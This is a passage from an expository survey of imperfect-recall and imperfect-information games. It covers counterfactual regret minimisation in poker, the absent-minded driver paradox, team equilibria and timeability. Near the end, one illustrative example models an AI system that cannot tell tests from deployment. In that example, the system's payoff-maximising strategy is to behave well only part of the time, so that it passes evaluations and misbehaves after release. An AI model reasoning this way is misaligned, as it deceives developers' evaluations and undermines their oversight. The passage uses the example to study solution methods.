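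This linear programme grows in proportion to the game tree. In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with 3.94 million information sets after merging suits. Larger games needed too much memory, because efficient methods for linear programmes use storage that grows with the square of the number of information sets.

According to Farina, one can simulate some learning methods exactly on the full list of pure strategies, in a reasonable time, without writing the list out. Researchers had long believed that working with the full list was hopeless, and partly for that reason built special algorithms for game trees.

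### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The algorithm plays the game against itself many times and adjusts the probability of each choice separately at each information set. *Regret* is how much more a player would have won with a different choice.

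Let ρ(h) be the probability of reaching node h if chance and the opponent play as they do but the player's own moves all lead there. This is the "counterfactual" part. Each round then has these steps:

1. For each action a at an information set I, compute its counterfactual value, V(I, a) = Σ ρ(h) × v(h, a), summing over the nodes of I. As before, v(h, a) is the expected payoff from taking a at h.
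2. Average these values using the current probabilities of the actions. This gives the value of current play.
3. Subtract the value of current play from the value of each action. The difference is the regret for not having taken that action, and the algorithm adds it to a running total.
4. In the next round, play each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose at random with equal probabilities. This rule is called *regret matching*.
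5. Keep an average of the strategies from all rounds. The average at each information set gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own moves made it more likely that play would get there.

V(I, a) is the expected utility of action a, except that it is not divided by the total of ρ(h), so a situation that the opponent and the cards rarely produce adds little to the regrets.

When Player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet, Player 1 may hold the Jack or the King, so the information set has two nodes. If both players start by choosing each action with equal probability, Player 1 bets half the time. Each deal has probability 1/6, so each node has a counterfactual reach of 1/12.

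- Folding loses 1 at both nodes and is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6.
- Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so it is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0.
- Current play is an even mixture of the two and is worth −1/12.

The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 + 1/12 = −1/12. Only calling has a positive total, so Player 2 always calls with the Queen in round 2.

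The other information sets change at the same time. A random opponent folds to half of all bets, so betting beats checking with every card, and Player 1 bets all of them in round 2. Player 2 now folds only the Jack, so Player 1's bluff with the Jack loses 2 against either card, while checking and then folding would have lost 1. The Jack's total regret is then 5/24 for checking and 3/24 for betting, so in round 3 Player 1 bluffs with probability 3/8.

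| Round | Player 1 bets the Jack | Player 1 bets the King | Queen's value of folding | Queen's value of calling | Player 2 calls with the Queen | Total regret for folding | Total regret for calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/12 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | −3/16 | −1/8 | 1 | −23/48 | 1/12 |

Player 2 has called with the Queen two rounds in a row, although the equilibrium frequency is 1/3. If Player 1 nearly stops bluffing, Player 2 will start losing by calling with the Queen, and the total regret for folding will climb. Strategies can swing back and forth like this from round to round for a long time, so the algorithm keeps their average.

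Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so a player can keep the regret for the whole game small by keeping the regret at each information set small. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player could have gained more than ε per round by switching to the best fixed strategy in hindsight, each player's average strategy is within 2ε of being a best response to the other's. Both results require perfect recall, and the second fails with three or more players.

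The memory that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs grows in proportion to the number of information sets, rather than the square of that number. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR on simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² game states, a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

### Merging information sets

Even so, Johanson calculated that an ordinary version of CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em and about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes) for the larger no-limit game. Programmers therefore solve a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, and use its solution in the real one. An abstraction merges information sets, so the program has to play the same way in all the merged situations.

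Programmers can merge bets by allowing only a few sizes in the small game. If an opponent bets an amount that is not in the small game, the program can treat it as a nearby size. Brown and Sandholm got much better results by solving the rest of the game again with the real bet included. Programmers can also merge hands, for example by grouping those with similar chances of winning.

A finer abstraction gives a better strategy if only one player's information sets are merged and that player has perfect recall. When both players' sets are merged, the finer abstraction is occasionally worse, because its solution is optimal against an opponent whose information sets are also merged. Researchers call this an *abstraction pathology*.

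Many programs also deliberately discard information about earlier cards. Suppose a program sorts hands into ten groups in each of hold'em's four betting rounds and remembers the group from every round. By the last round it must distinguish 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 histories, but it sorts its present hand into only ten groups. If it discards the earlier groups, it can sort the present hand into 10,000 groups instead. It still remembers the betting.

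This is the programmer's choice. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) observe in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that a game cannot force real people to forget. Because the merged game lacks perfect recall, CFR loses its guarantee. Bowling and colleagues call such abstractions powerful but unsound.

### What forgetting costs

The usual grouping methods use only the current hand and how it might develop. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated the maximum number of Texas hold'em hands such a method can tell apart, however many groups the programmer allows.

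| Betting round | Distinct hands after merging suits | Distinguishable without the past | Distinguishable with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Three shared cards | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Four shared cards | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Five shared cards | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The number falls sharply in the last round because no more cards are to come. A hand can then be described only by how often it wins, ties and loses against the hands an opponent could hold, and many different hands share the same three percentages. These percentages also treat all opposing hands as equally likely, even though the betting has made some more likely than others. The order in which the shared cards were dealt gives a clue to which hands are more likely.

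To test whether ignoring the past hurts actual play, they designed Numeral211 hold'em, a two-player game with 40 cards, two private cards each, two shared cards and three betting rounds. The game is small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. In the third round, a method that ignores the past can distinguish 3,957 kinds of hand, one that uses it can distinguish 51,228, and a lossless one can distinguish 62,020. They solved the game with CFR under each grouping, once with only one player's hands merged and once with both players'. The strategies that ignored the past were clearly more exploitable in both cases. Those that used it came close to the lossless ones.

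That comparison is uneven because the better grouping had almost 13 times as many kinds of hand. A second paper from the same team, *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), removes the difference. Its method describes each hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning in the current and earlier rounds, then sorts similar hands into as many groups as the programmer wants. When both groupings had 3,957 groups in the third round, the new method still beat the best possible grouping that ignores earlier rounds, under all four weightings of past and present that were tested.

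They also compared it with two established methods, including the one used in the leading poker programs, at 100, 225 and 396 groups for the three rounds. The new method had lower exploitability under all four weightings. It did best when the present round counted 16 times as much as the first and 4 times as much as the second. In this game, keeping some information from earlier rounds therefore helped, even though the program distinguished between present hands less precisely. The game was small and had fixed bets, and it is still unknown whether the gain is as large in no-limit hold'em.

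### Limit hold'em solved

In 1997 Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought full-scale poker would probably never be solved. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit hold'em. Their only abstraction was to merge hands that are equivalent except for their suits, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, several hundred times as many as in the largest simplified version solved before.

They used CFR+, a variant by the programmer Oskari Tammelin in which regret totals never fall below zero. In the Kuhn poker example, Player 1's total regret for checking the Jack was −1/8 after the first round. If the algorithm had reset it to zero, the total after the second round would have been 1/3 instead of 5/24, and Player 1 would have bluffed with probability 3/11 instead of 3/8. The program can therefore return to an action that looked bad early on as soon as it proves useful, without first having to offset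 a negative total. The strategies from single rounds of CFR+ also came close to equilibrium, so the team could use the last one and discard the average.

The computation would have needed 262 terabytes in its simplest form. Compression reduced this to less than 17 terabytes, which the team spread across the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each round took 61 minutes on average. After 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

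To decide whether the program's expected loss to a perfect opponent was close enough to zero, the researchers imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always using the best response to the program. Because of luck, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over those 61 million hands, the player would need an edge of at least 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per hand to be reasonably sure of finishing ahead. This player's edge is only 0.986 thousandths, so the researchers called the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy is good when played from the start of the game, but may not be correct in every position that could arise through mistakes.

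The solution also established the value of the game. The dealer, who acts last in three of the four betting rounds, wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The dealer should almost never open by just calling, and the program does so 0.06% of the time.

### No-limit play

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus was the first to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017, it won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand against four of them over 120,000 hands. It used a form of CFR to compute a blueprint strategy for an abstraction of the game, then solved the later part of each hand again in more detail during play. In 2019, their program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to converge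 to an equilibrium, and playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing on average, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

Beating professionals is a weaker achievement than solving the game. No-limit hold'em has 10¹⁶¹ information sets, too many for anyone to compute a best response to Libratus, so the program's exact exploitability is unknown, whereas that of the limit hold'em program is known to three digits. When limit hold'em was solved, Bowling told Inside Science that the no-limit game would probably never be solved. No method that stores even one number for each information set could solve it.

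Neural networks can avoid the storage problem because they can estimate probabilities for situations that did not come up in training. In *KrwEmd*, Fu and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that programs using these networks had not yet surpassed Libratus, and suggested that a network has trouble learning what hands are worth and how to play them at the same time. The comparison with Libratus is loose, since ReBeL, one of the programs they listed, beat a single professional by a wider margin than Libratus averaged against four, though over far fewer hands.

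Some newer poker programs search only the part of the game in play and use neural networks to estimate the values beyond it. These programs never list the information sets of the whole game, and neither do the programs that beat the best Stratego and Generals.io players.

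## Players who forget: the absent-minded driver

A poker program that discards earlier cards still keeps a record of the betting, so it can count the decisions it has made. A player is *absent-minded* if some path through the game tree passes through one of their information sets more than once, which means they may not know how many decisions they have made. The player who chose L or R and then forgot the choice was not absent-minded, because they knew they were making their second decision.

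Kuhn's definition of a game excluded such players, and theorists mostly ignored them for the next forty years. Then Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. His two decision nodes therefore form one information set, although one comes after the other on the same path.

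The driver has only two pure strategies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Neither gets him home, because he would have to continue at one node and exit at the other. If he tosses a coin at each intersection, he ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/2, at home with probability 1/4 and at the motel with probability 1/4, which averages 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

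4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1/3, and the plan is worth 4/3.

### When randomising helps

A lone player who is not absent-minded never needs to randomise. John Isbell proved this in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce the argument. If no path meets an information set twice, the probability of choosing an action there is a factor in the probability of each ending at most once. With the player's other choices fixed, the expected payoff is then a weighted average of the actions' values, so the player loses nothing by always taking the best action. Repeating this step at every information set turns any behaviour strategy into a pure strategy that does at least as well. The step fails for the driver because the probability of reaching the motel is p², which has p as a factor twice.

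They also prove a converse. For any tree with an absent-minded player, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than every pure strategy. One such assignment pays 1 at an ending whose path requires two different actions at the same information set, and 0 everywhere else. The driver's home is such an ending.

The driver can get home only if he tosses the coin on the road, at each intersection. If he tosses it once at the bar and follows the result for the whole drive, he is choosing at random between plans worth 0 and 1, neither of which takes him home. His best behaviour strategy therefore has no equivalent mixed strategy.

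### Second thoughts at the intersection

Suppose first that the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, and continuing as planned is worth 1, so he wants to exit. But a driver who reasons like this would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first intersection, where he should continue.

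A coin does not remove the difficulty. Let a be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection, and let p be the probability of continuing that he is now considering, both here and at any later intersection. From the second intersection he can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, so his expected payoff is

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

Setting the derivative, 7a − 3 − 6ap, to zero gives the best choice,

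p = max(0, (7a − 3)/(6a)).

This equals the planned 2/3 only if a = 1, when he is certain that he is at the first intersection. But his plan takes him to the second intersection two thirds as often as to the first, so a = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and the formula gives p = 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice the planned probability, and by his calculation this raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who exits with probability 2/3 at each intersection he reaches averages only 1, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

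New information or a change in taste can be a good reason to abandon a plan. The driver has neither, since he knew all along that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between the principle that nobody needs to reconsider an optimal plan unless something has changed and the principle that a player should always maximise expected payoff given their present beliefs.

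The only plan the driver would keep after this kind of reconsideration is to exit with probability 5/9. With p = 4/9, the belief a is 9/13 and the formula gives 4/9 again. But judged at the bar, this plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

### Beliefs at a set that play can visit twice

The belief of 0.6 is the first intersection's reach probability, 1, divided by the total for the information set, 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. This division is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule when play can visit only one node of the set, because the total is then the probability of reaching the set. Here the driver must pass the first intersection to reach the second, so the two events overlap and their total is not a probability.

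Piccione and Rubinstein keep the formula but interpret it as a frequency. If the driver made this trip every night, he would meet 5/3 intersections per trip on average, and three fifths of those would be the first intersection. They call beliefs that match such frequencies *consistent*.

They also consider another rule, which divides the probability of each complete path equally among the visits on it. Under the driver's plan, a third of trips end at the first exit and contain one visit. The other two thirds contain two visits, so a = 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The best probability of continuing is then 5/12, which still differs from the plan's 2/3.

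This equal division can lead the driver to accept a losing bet. Suppose a coin toss sends him down a road with one intersection or a road with two, and he always continues. If he divides each path's probability equally among its intersections, he gives the short road a probability of 1/2 at every intersection, so he accepts a bet that pays him $1.10 on the short road and costs him $1 on the long one. On the long road he takes the bet twice, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. A driver who uses frequencies gives the short road a probability of 1/3 and declines. Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless said they had no firm view about which rule was right. Philosophers know this example, with awakenings in place of intersections, as the Sleeping Beauty problem, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls the frequency rule "generalised thirding",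 after the answer of 1/3.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, a note by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, shows that frequencies can also justify a change of valuation. A driver tosses a coin at each of two exits to decide whether to leave the road. At each intersection, a passenger who forgets any earlier intersection may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. A ticket bought before the trip loses $5 on average, because the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both. But a passenger who buys at every intersection spends an average of $45 per trip and wins $200 a quarter of the time, which gives an average profit of $5. The second ticket is a good buy because the car has already passed one exit. The passenger is therefore right to value the ticket more highly on the road than at home, even though every trip reaches at least one intersection.

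### Holding the other intersection fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the driver's considerations change on the road but denied that this leads to any inconsistency. Their argument has three premises:

1. At an intersection, the driver decides only what to do there. He cannot decide what happens at the other one, where he is not.
2. Whatever reasoning he follows at one intersection, he would also follow at the other, and he knows this.
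3. He can coordinate the two decisions only at the planning stage, since on the road he forgets.

The earlier formula violates the first premise because it lets the driver choose p for both intersections at once. The corrected calculation holds the probability of continuing at the other intersection fixed at q, so the driver's belief that he is at the first intersection is 1/(1 + q).

| Action now | Payoff if this is the first intersection | Payoff if this is the second | Expected payoff |
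|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 4q/(1 + q) |
| Continue | 4 − 3q | 1 | (4 − 2q)/(1 + q) |

If q = 2/3, both actions are worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from his plan. If q is below 2/3, continuing is better, so he should continue for certain. By the second premise he would do the same at the other intersection, so q would be 1, which is a contradiction. If q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain, so q would be 0, which is also a contradiction. Only the original plan satisfies both premises.

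This agreement arises because the advantage of continuing over exiting, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), is the slope of the planning payoff 4q − 3q² divided by the average number of intersections per trip. At the best plan the slope is zero, so the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved in their original paper that an optimal plan always passes a test of this kind, and they thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped the proof. Both sides therefore accept the calculation but disagree about whether the first premise is the only sensible one.

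In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein called the premises plausible but not compulsory. Aumann and colleagues had described control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process persuades the driver that changing his mind now is a single event, with no bearing on what he will do when he meets identical circumstances later. This question is awkward because, under the second premise, he reasons in the same way at both intersections.

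Piccione and Rubinstein also returned to the driver who has no coin to randomize with. If he plans to continue, exiting gives him an expected payoff of 2 and continuing gives him 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 4. He therefore has a reason to abandon either plan, even when his action at the other intersection is held fixed. Aumann and colleagues found this version uninteresting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox at full strength, since people do not always have a random device.

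Other economists and computer scientists used different arguments to reach the plan of exiting with probability 1/3. Joseph Halpern let the driver reconsider only at the first intersection, which makes a = 1. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that a driver who can infer his position from his wish to change the plan should also infer something from not wishing to change it. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, one for each intersection, and let chance decide who moves first. The two-agent game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no forgetful driver can achieve.

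Rabinowicz (2001), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, explained the driver's second thoughts by a change in what he can still do. At the bar he can choose a strategy for the whole trip. On the road he knows he may already be at the second intersection, where it is too late to carry out any strategy in full. His situation is therefore different, even though he has seen nothing unexpected. This explains why the two evaluations differ, but not which one he should follow once he is on the road.

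The proof that optimal plans pass the test also depends on the information sets forming a partition. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, gave a counterexample in which they do not, and found that in such problems a driver with more information may do worse.

### The driver in the laboratory

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) tested whether people revise their plans in this way. They had 144 students in Jena make plans for 56 maps, each showing a road like the driver's with its own payoffs and background colour. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at every intersection. The students then saw each map twice more, in a sequence of 144 maps, and filled an urn each time. One of these urns was used at the first intersection and the other at the second. The maps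 were so numerous and similar that the students could recognise very few of them.

In one version of the experiment, the first viewing always counted for the first intersection. In another, the computer chose at random which intersection the first viewing counted for. On the ten kinds of road where the second exit was the best ending, students' average probability of continuing fell to 69% of the planned figure in the fixed-order version and 85% in the random-order version.

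One kind of road multiplied the driver's own payoffs by ten, so the best plan was to continue 67% of the time. In the fixed-order version, students who also had to guess which intersection they were at planned to continue 78% of the time but did so only 44% of the time. Students who did not have to guess planned to continue 77% of the time and did so 53% of the time.

Plans changed in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts, but the students may not have reasoned as the driver does. On that same road, students who guessed they were at the first intersection continued 84% of the time, and those who guessed the second continued 32% of the time. Guesses also affected choices when the order was random and a guess was no better than a coin toss. Students seem to have treated their guesses as knowledge. With a fixed order, they could also gain by continuing early in the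 session and exiting later, which may explain why their plans changed more in that version.

### A forgetful player as a team

Isbell, like Thompson, thought of such a player as a team. His was an organisation that "forgets" what one member knew when another acts, either because the members cannot communicate or because their instructions have to be simple.

Suppose we treat the bridge partners North and South as one player. This player sees North's cards when North bids, but no longer knows them when it is South's turn. An information set on South's turn therefore joins nodes where the player earlier saw different cards, so the player lacks perfect recall. It is not absent-minded, because everyone at the table can count the bids and the cards played, and so the player always knows how far the game has gone.

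Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in both directions in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. A mixed strategy is like the partners tossing one coin together before they go to their separate rooms, and a behaviour strategy is like each partner tossing their own coin.

The absent-minded driver becomes a team of two people who receive identical instructions and don't know which of them acts first. If the two could receive different instructions, one would exit and the other continue, as in Gilboa's second equilibrium. Levati and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Huck and Müller, pairs who played together repeatedly learned to divide the roles this way.

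Better memory never hurts a lone player, who can always ignore it. When there is an opponent, better memory can hurt, and a player may gain by being known to forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider the sale of a piece of information. The buyer wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless they buy it, the sale can go ahead. People cannot credibly make such a commitment, but Schlegel and Sun argue that software running in secure hardware can.

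### Computing the best plan

The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial in his probability of continuing. Any player's expected payoff is likewise a polynomial in their action probabilities, because the probability of each ending is a product of action probabilities. Conversely, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, describe how to turn any polynomial into a game for one forgetful player. Chance picks one of the polynomial's terms at random, and the player makes one decision for each factor in that term. If the player chooses the matching action every time, the payoff is the term's coefficient multiplied by the number of terms. For a factor of x², the player passes through the same information set twice.

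Planning for a forgetful player is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial. With perfect recall, a lone player can find the best plan by working backwards. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that without it, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, even if the answer may be off by a small fixed margin. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. The exact version is harder still, as far as anyone knows. According to *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), asking whether a lone player can get a positive payoff is equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

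Opponents add to the difficulty because a game may then have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's exercise. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that even deciding whether a zero-sum game between one absent-minded player and an opponent with perfect recall has such an equilibrium is at least as hard as solving such a polynomial system.

Carminati and colleagues compare two-team games in which the teams can or cannot coordinate their random choices. They prove that finding the best guaranteed strategy is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ if teammates can agree on a joint random plan, and for Σ₂ᴾ if they must randomise separately. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" and is the harder class unless the two turn out to be the same. Carminati and colleagues also convert team games into equivalent games with perfect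 recall, so that programs can solve them with counterfactual regret minimisation. The size of their representation grows at most in proportion to

N × (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

where N is the number of nodes, b is the largest number of actions at any node, and k measures how much some teammates know that others do not. With two actions, each increase of k by one triples the bound. The method is fast when teammates have few secrets from each other.

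It can also be hard to work out how much memory is worth. A driver who could count exits would earn 4 instead of 4/3, three times as much. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines the *value of recall* as the largest such ratio over all non-negative payoffs, so it depends only on the tree, the chance probabilities and the information sets. The paper proves that computing this value is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for players who are not absent-minded. For players with perfect recall, the corresponding question about the value of seeing everything is only NP-complete. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer cannot tell a good car from a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Inspecting the car can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.

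Since the best plan is so hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues look for strategies that pass the test of Aumann and colleagues, in which the player changes one decision and holds everything else fixed. Such a strategy need not be the best, as one of their own examples makes clear. A developer tests an AI system in simulation at most twice, going ahead with each test with probability 4/5, and then releases it. The system cannot tell a test from real use, so all its decisions lie in one information set. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. After release, bad behaviour pays the system 10 and good behaviour pays 1. If the system behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

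(1/5 + 4/5 × g × (1/5 + 4/5 × g)) × (10 − 9g).

Always behaving badly earns 2 and passes the test, because a single good action would be worth only 1.8. But behaving well about 55% of the time earns roughly 2.43.

Tewolde and colleagues compared several methods on 61 problems, some with more than 20 million nodes. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished only 28% of them within the time limit, which was four hours for most problems. Variants of regret matching, the rule used in counterfactual regret minimisation, equalled the best payoff found by any method in 70% to 74% of the problems. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, did so in 44%.

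Zheng and colleagues instead aim for the best plan with a proof that nothing beats it. For the driver, the proof fits on one line:

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no plan earns more than 4/3, and only p = 2/3 earns exactly that. Their method looks for a similar sum-of-squares expression for any forgetful player's payoff, allowing squares of higher and higher degree. It finds the exact optimum after finitely many steps for almost all payoffs. If the player is not absent-minded, the number of information sets limits how many steps it needs.

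The method's running time rises quickly with the number of information sets. On random one-player games with three actions at each information set and payoff polynomials of degree 4, it took 0.02 seconds with two information sets and 44 minutes with nine. Gradient descent was faster on the larger games, but on average 71% to 88% of its random starting points led to the best plan, and in some games only about 1% did.

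## What information partitions leave out

Game trees use the same dashed line for the absent-minded driver's two intersections and a poker player's two possible deals, although the driver's uncertainty comes from his memory and the poker player's comes from the rules.

### Rules and memory

Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue that theorists should describe the rules of a game independently of the people who play it. They call this the *separation principle*. Theorists already follow it for payoffs, since they use the rules to determine how much money each player gets and specify each player's attitude to money separately.

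An information partition can depend on a player's memory as well as on the rules of the game. Suppose Alice leaves home and cannot remember whether she locked the door. She can go back and check, or carry on. The tree has one node where she locked it and one where she did not, and both belong to a single information set, even though no rule hid her action from her. For someone who remembered, the tree would need two information sets.

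Battigalli and Generoso instead describe the flow of information. After each move, the rules determine a message for each player, which also lists the actions now open to them. In chess, these messages vary with the setting:

- In a friendly game without written notes, players see each move and the resulting position.
- In a tournament or online, they also have a log of all the moves.
- In blind chess, they hear only the latest move and must keep the position in their heads.

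Chess has perfect information, so its standard game tree is the same whether people play online with the full move list shown, in a friendly game over a board, or blind. The differences between these settings matter to players with poor memories. A player who remembered only the latest message would know the whole game so far online, the position and the latest move in the friendly game, and only the latest move in blind chess.

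Memory is then a separate part of the model. For each sequence of messages and actions that a player may have experienced, it specifies which sequences the player thinks possible afterwards. A player with perfect memory thinks only the true sequence possible. Another player might remember how often each message came but not the order. The absent-minded driver gets the same message, "You are at a crossing", at both intersections. The rules still distinguish the intersections, because his full experience is longer at the second one. He confuses them only because he remembers nothing but the latest message.

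Battigalli and Generoso prove that an information partition has perfect recall exactly when some set of rules about which messages a player receives would produce it for a player with perfect memory. They also prove that every information partition, including the absent-minded driver's, can be produced by some combination of message rules and memory.

Different combinations of what a player is told and what he remembers can give the same partition. Suppose Chloe picks Ann or Bob, the person she picks goes left or right, and Dave then moves, knowing the direction but not who chose it. Dave may never have been told who chose, or he may have known and forgotten. His partition is the same either way, and it has perfect recall because he has made no earlier decision. A player can therefore have forgotten something even when his partition has perfect recall.

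The classical model doesn't record why a player confuses the nodes in an information set. This omission matters little for solving a game, because the value of an action depends on which nodes are in the set and how likely each is. The reason does matter to someone who wants to change the game. A lock that displayed its state would help Alice, but no reminder can help a poker player who never saw the opponent's card.

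### Games that a clock would spoil

A player can learn from receiving a message as well as from its content. In Selten's horse, Player 3 moves without knowing whether Player 1 or Player 2 went down. If Player 3 were told to wait after Player 1 went across, they could later work out that Player 2 had gone down. Battigalli and Generoso therefore allow rules under which Player 3 receives no message until their turn.

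Player 3 might still infer something about the earlier moves from the time on a clock. An organiser can prevent this by asking Player 1 to move at noon, Player 2 at one o'clock and Player 3 at two, whatever the others have done.

Jakobsen and colleagues describe a game for which no such timetable exists. A fair coin decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether they went first, and gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each player has one information set with two nodes, so any guess is worth 1/2. The game has perfect recall because each player moves only once.

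Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players moves first, and neither is told the result. If the organiser asks one player at noon and the other at one o'clock, both can tell from the clock who went first. To prevent this, each player's turn would have to come at the same time whether they went first or second. This is impossible, because Player 1's time would have to be earlier than Player 2's for heads and later for tails. Random times do not solve the problem, because the same contradiction applies to the average times.

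The organiser could ask both players at once, but not if the second player gets a question only when the first has guessed correctly. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore require some minimum time between one move and the next.

They call a game *exactly timeable* if it has a timetable that reveals nothing. The test for this is simple:

1. Shrink each information set to a single point.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another wherever a branch of the tree leads from the first set to the second.
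3. Look for a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The game is exactly timeable if there is none.

Kuhn poker passes because its arrows run only from Player 1's opening to Player 2's decisions and on to Player 1's second decisions. The coin game fails because arrows run both ways between the two players' sets, and the game in which an employer invites two candidates in an unknown order fails for the same reason. The absent-minded driver's game also fails because an arrow leads from his information set back to itself.

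### Approximate timetables

A random starting time can almost hide the order. Suppose the organiser picks a minute from 1 to 100 at random, asks the first player then, and asks the second player one minute later. Someone asked in minute 1 knows they are first, and someone asked in minute 101 knows they are second. At any other time, both possibilities are equally likely. Neither player learns anything in 98% of games, and each player's expected payoff rises only from 0.5 to

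0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has approximate timetables of this kind. They measure the information leaked by timing with ε, a limit on how much the probabilities of the times a player observes can differ between two nodes of the same information set. In games with perfect recall and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player who moves at most m times gains at most mε from observing the times.

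However, an approximate timetable may take extremely long. For every whole number r there is a game that takes at least

2^(2^(…^(2^(1/ε)))),

with r twos in the tower, once ε is small enough. The game for r = 2 has 35 players who each move at most six times. With two twos and ε = 1/100, the formula gives a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits.

The time required grows so fast because players who move several times can compare the times of their moves. A player who has moved twice knows the gap between the two moves, and one who has moved three times knows the ratio between two gaps. The organiser has to disguise the times, the gaps and the ratios, and each further level of comparison requires exponentially more time than the one before.

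Giving the players imprecise clocks does not necessarily help. If the organiser can stretch or shrink their sense of time only up to a fixed factor, some games still need an amount of time that grows as a tower of exponentials. If the possible distortion grows without limit over longer periods, every game has an exact timetable.

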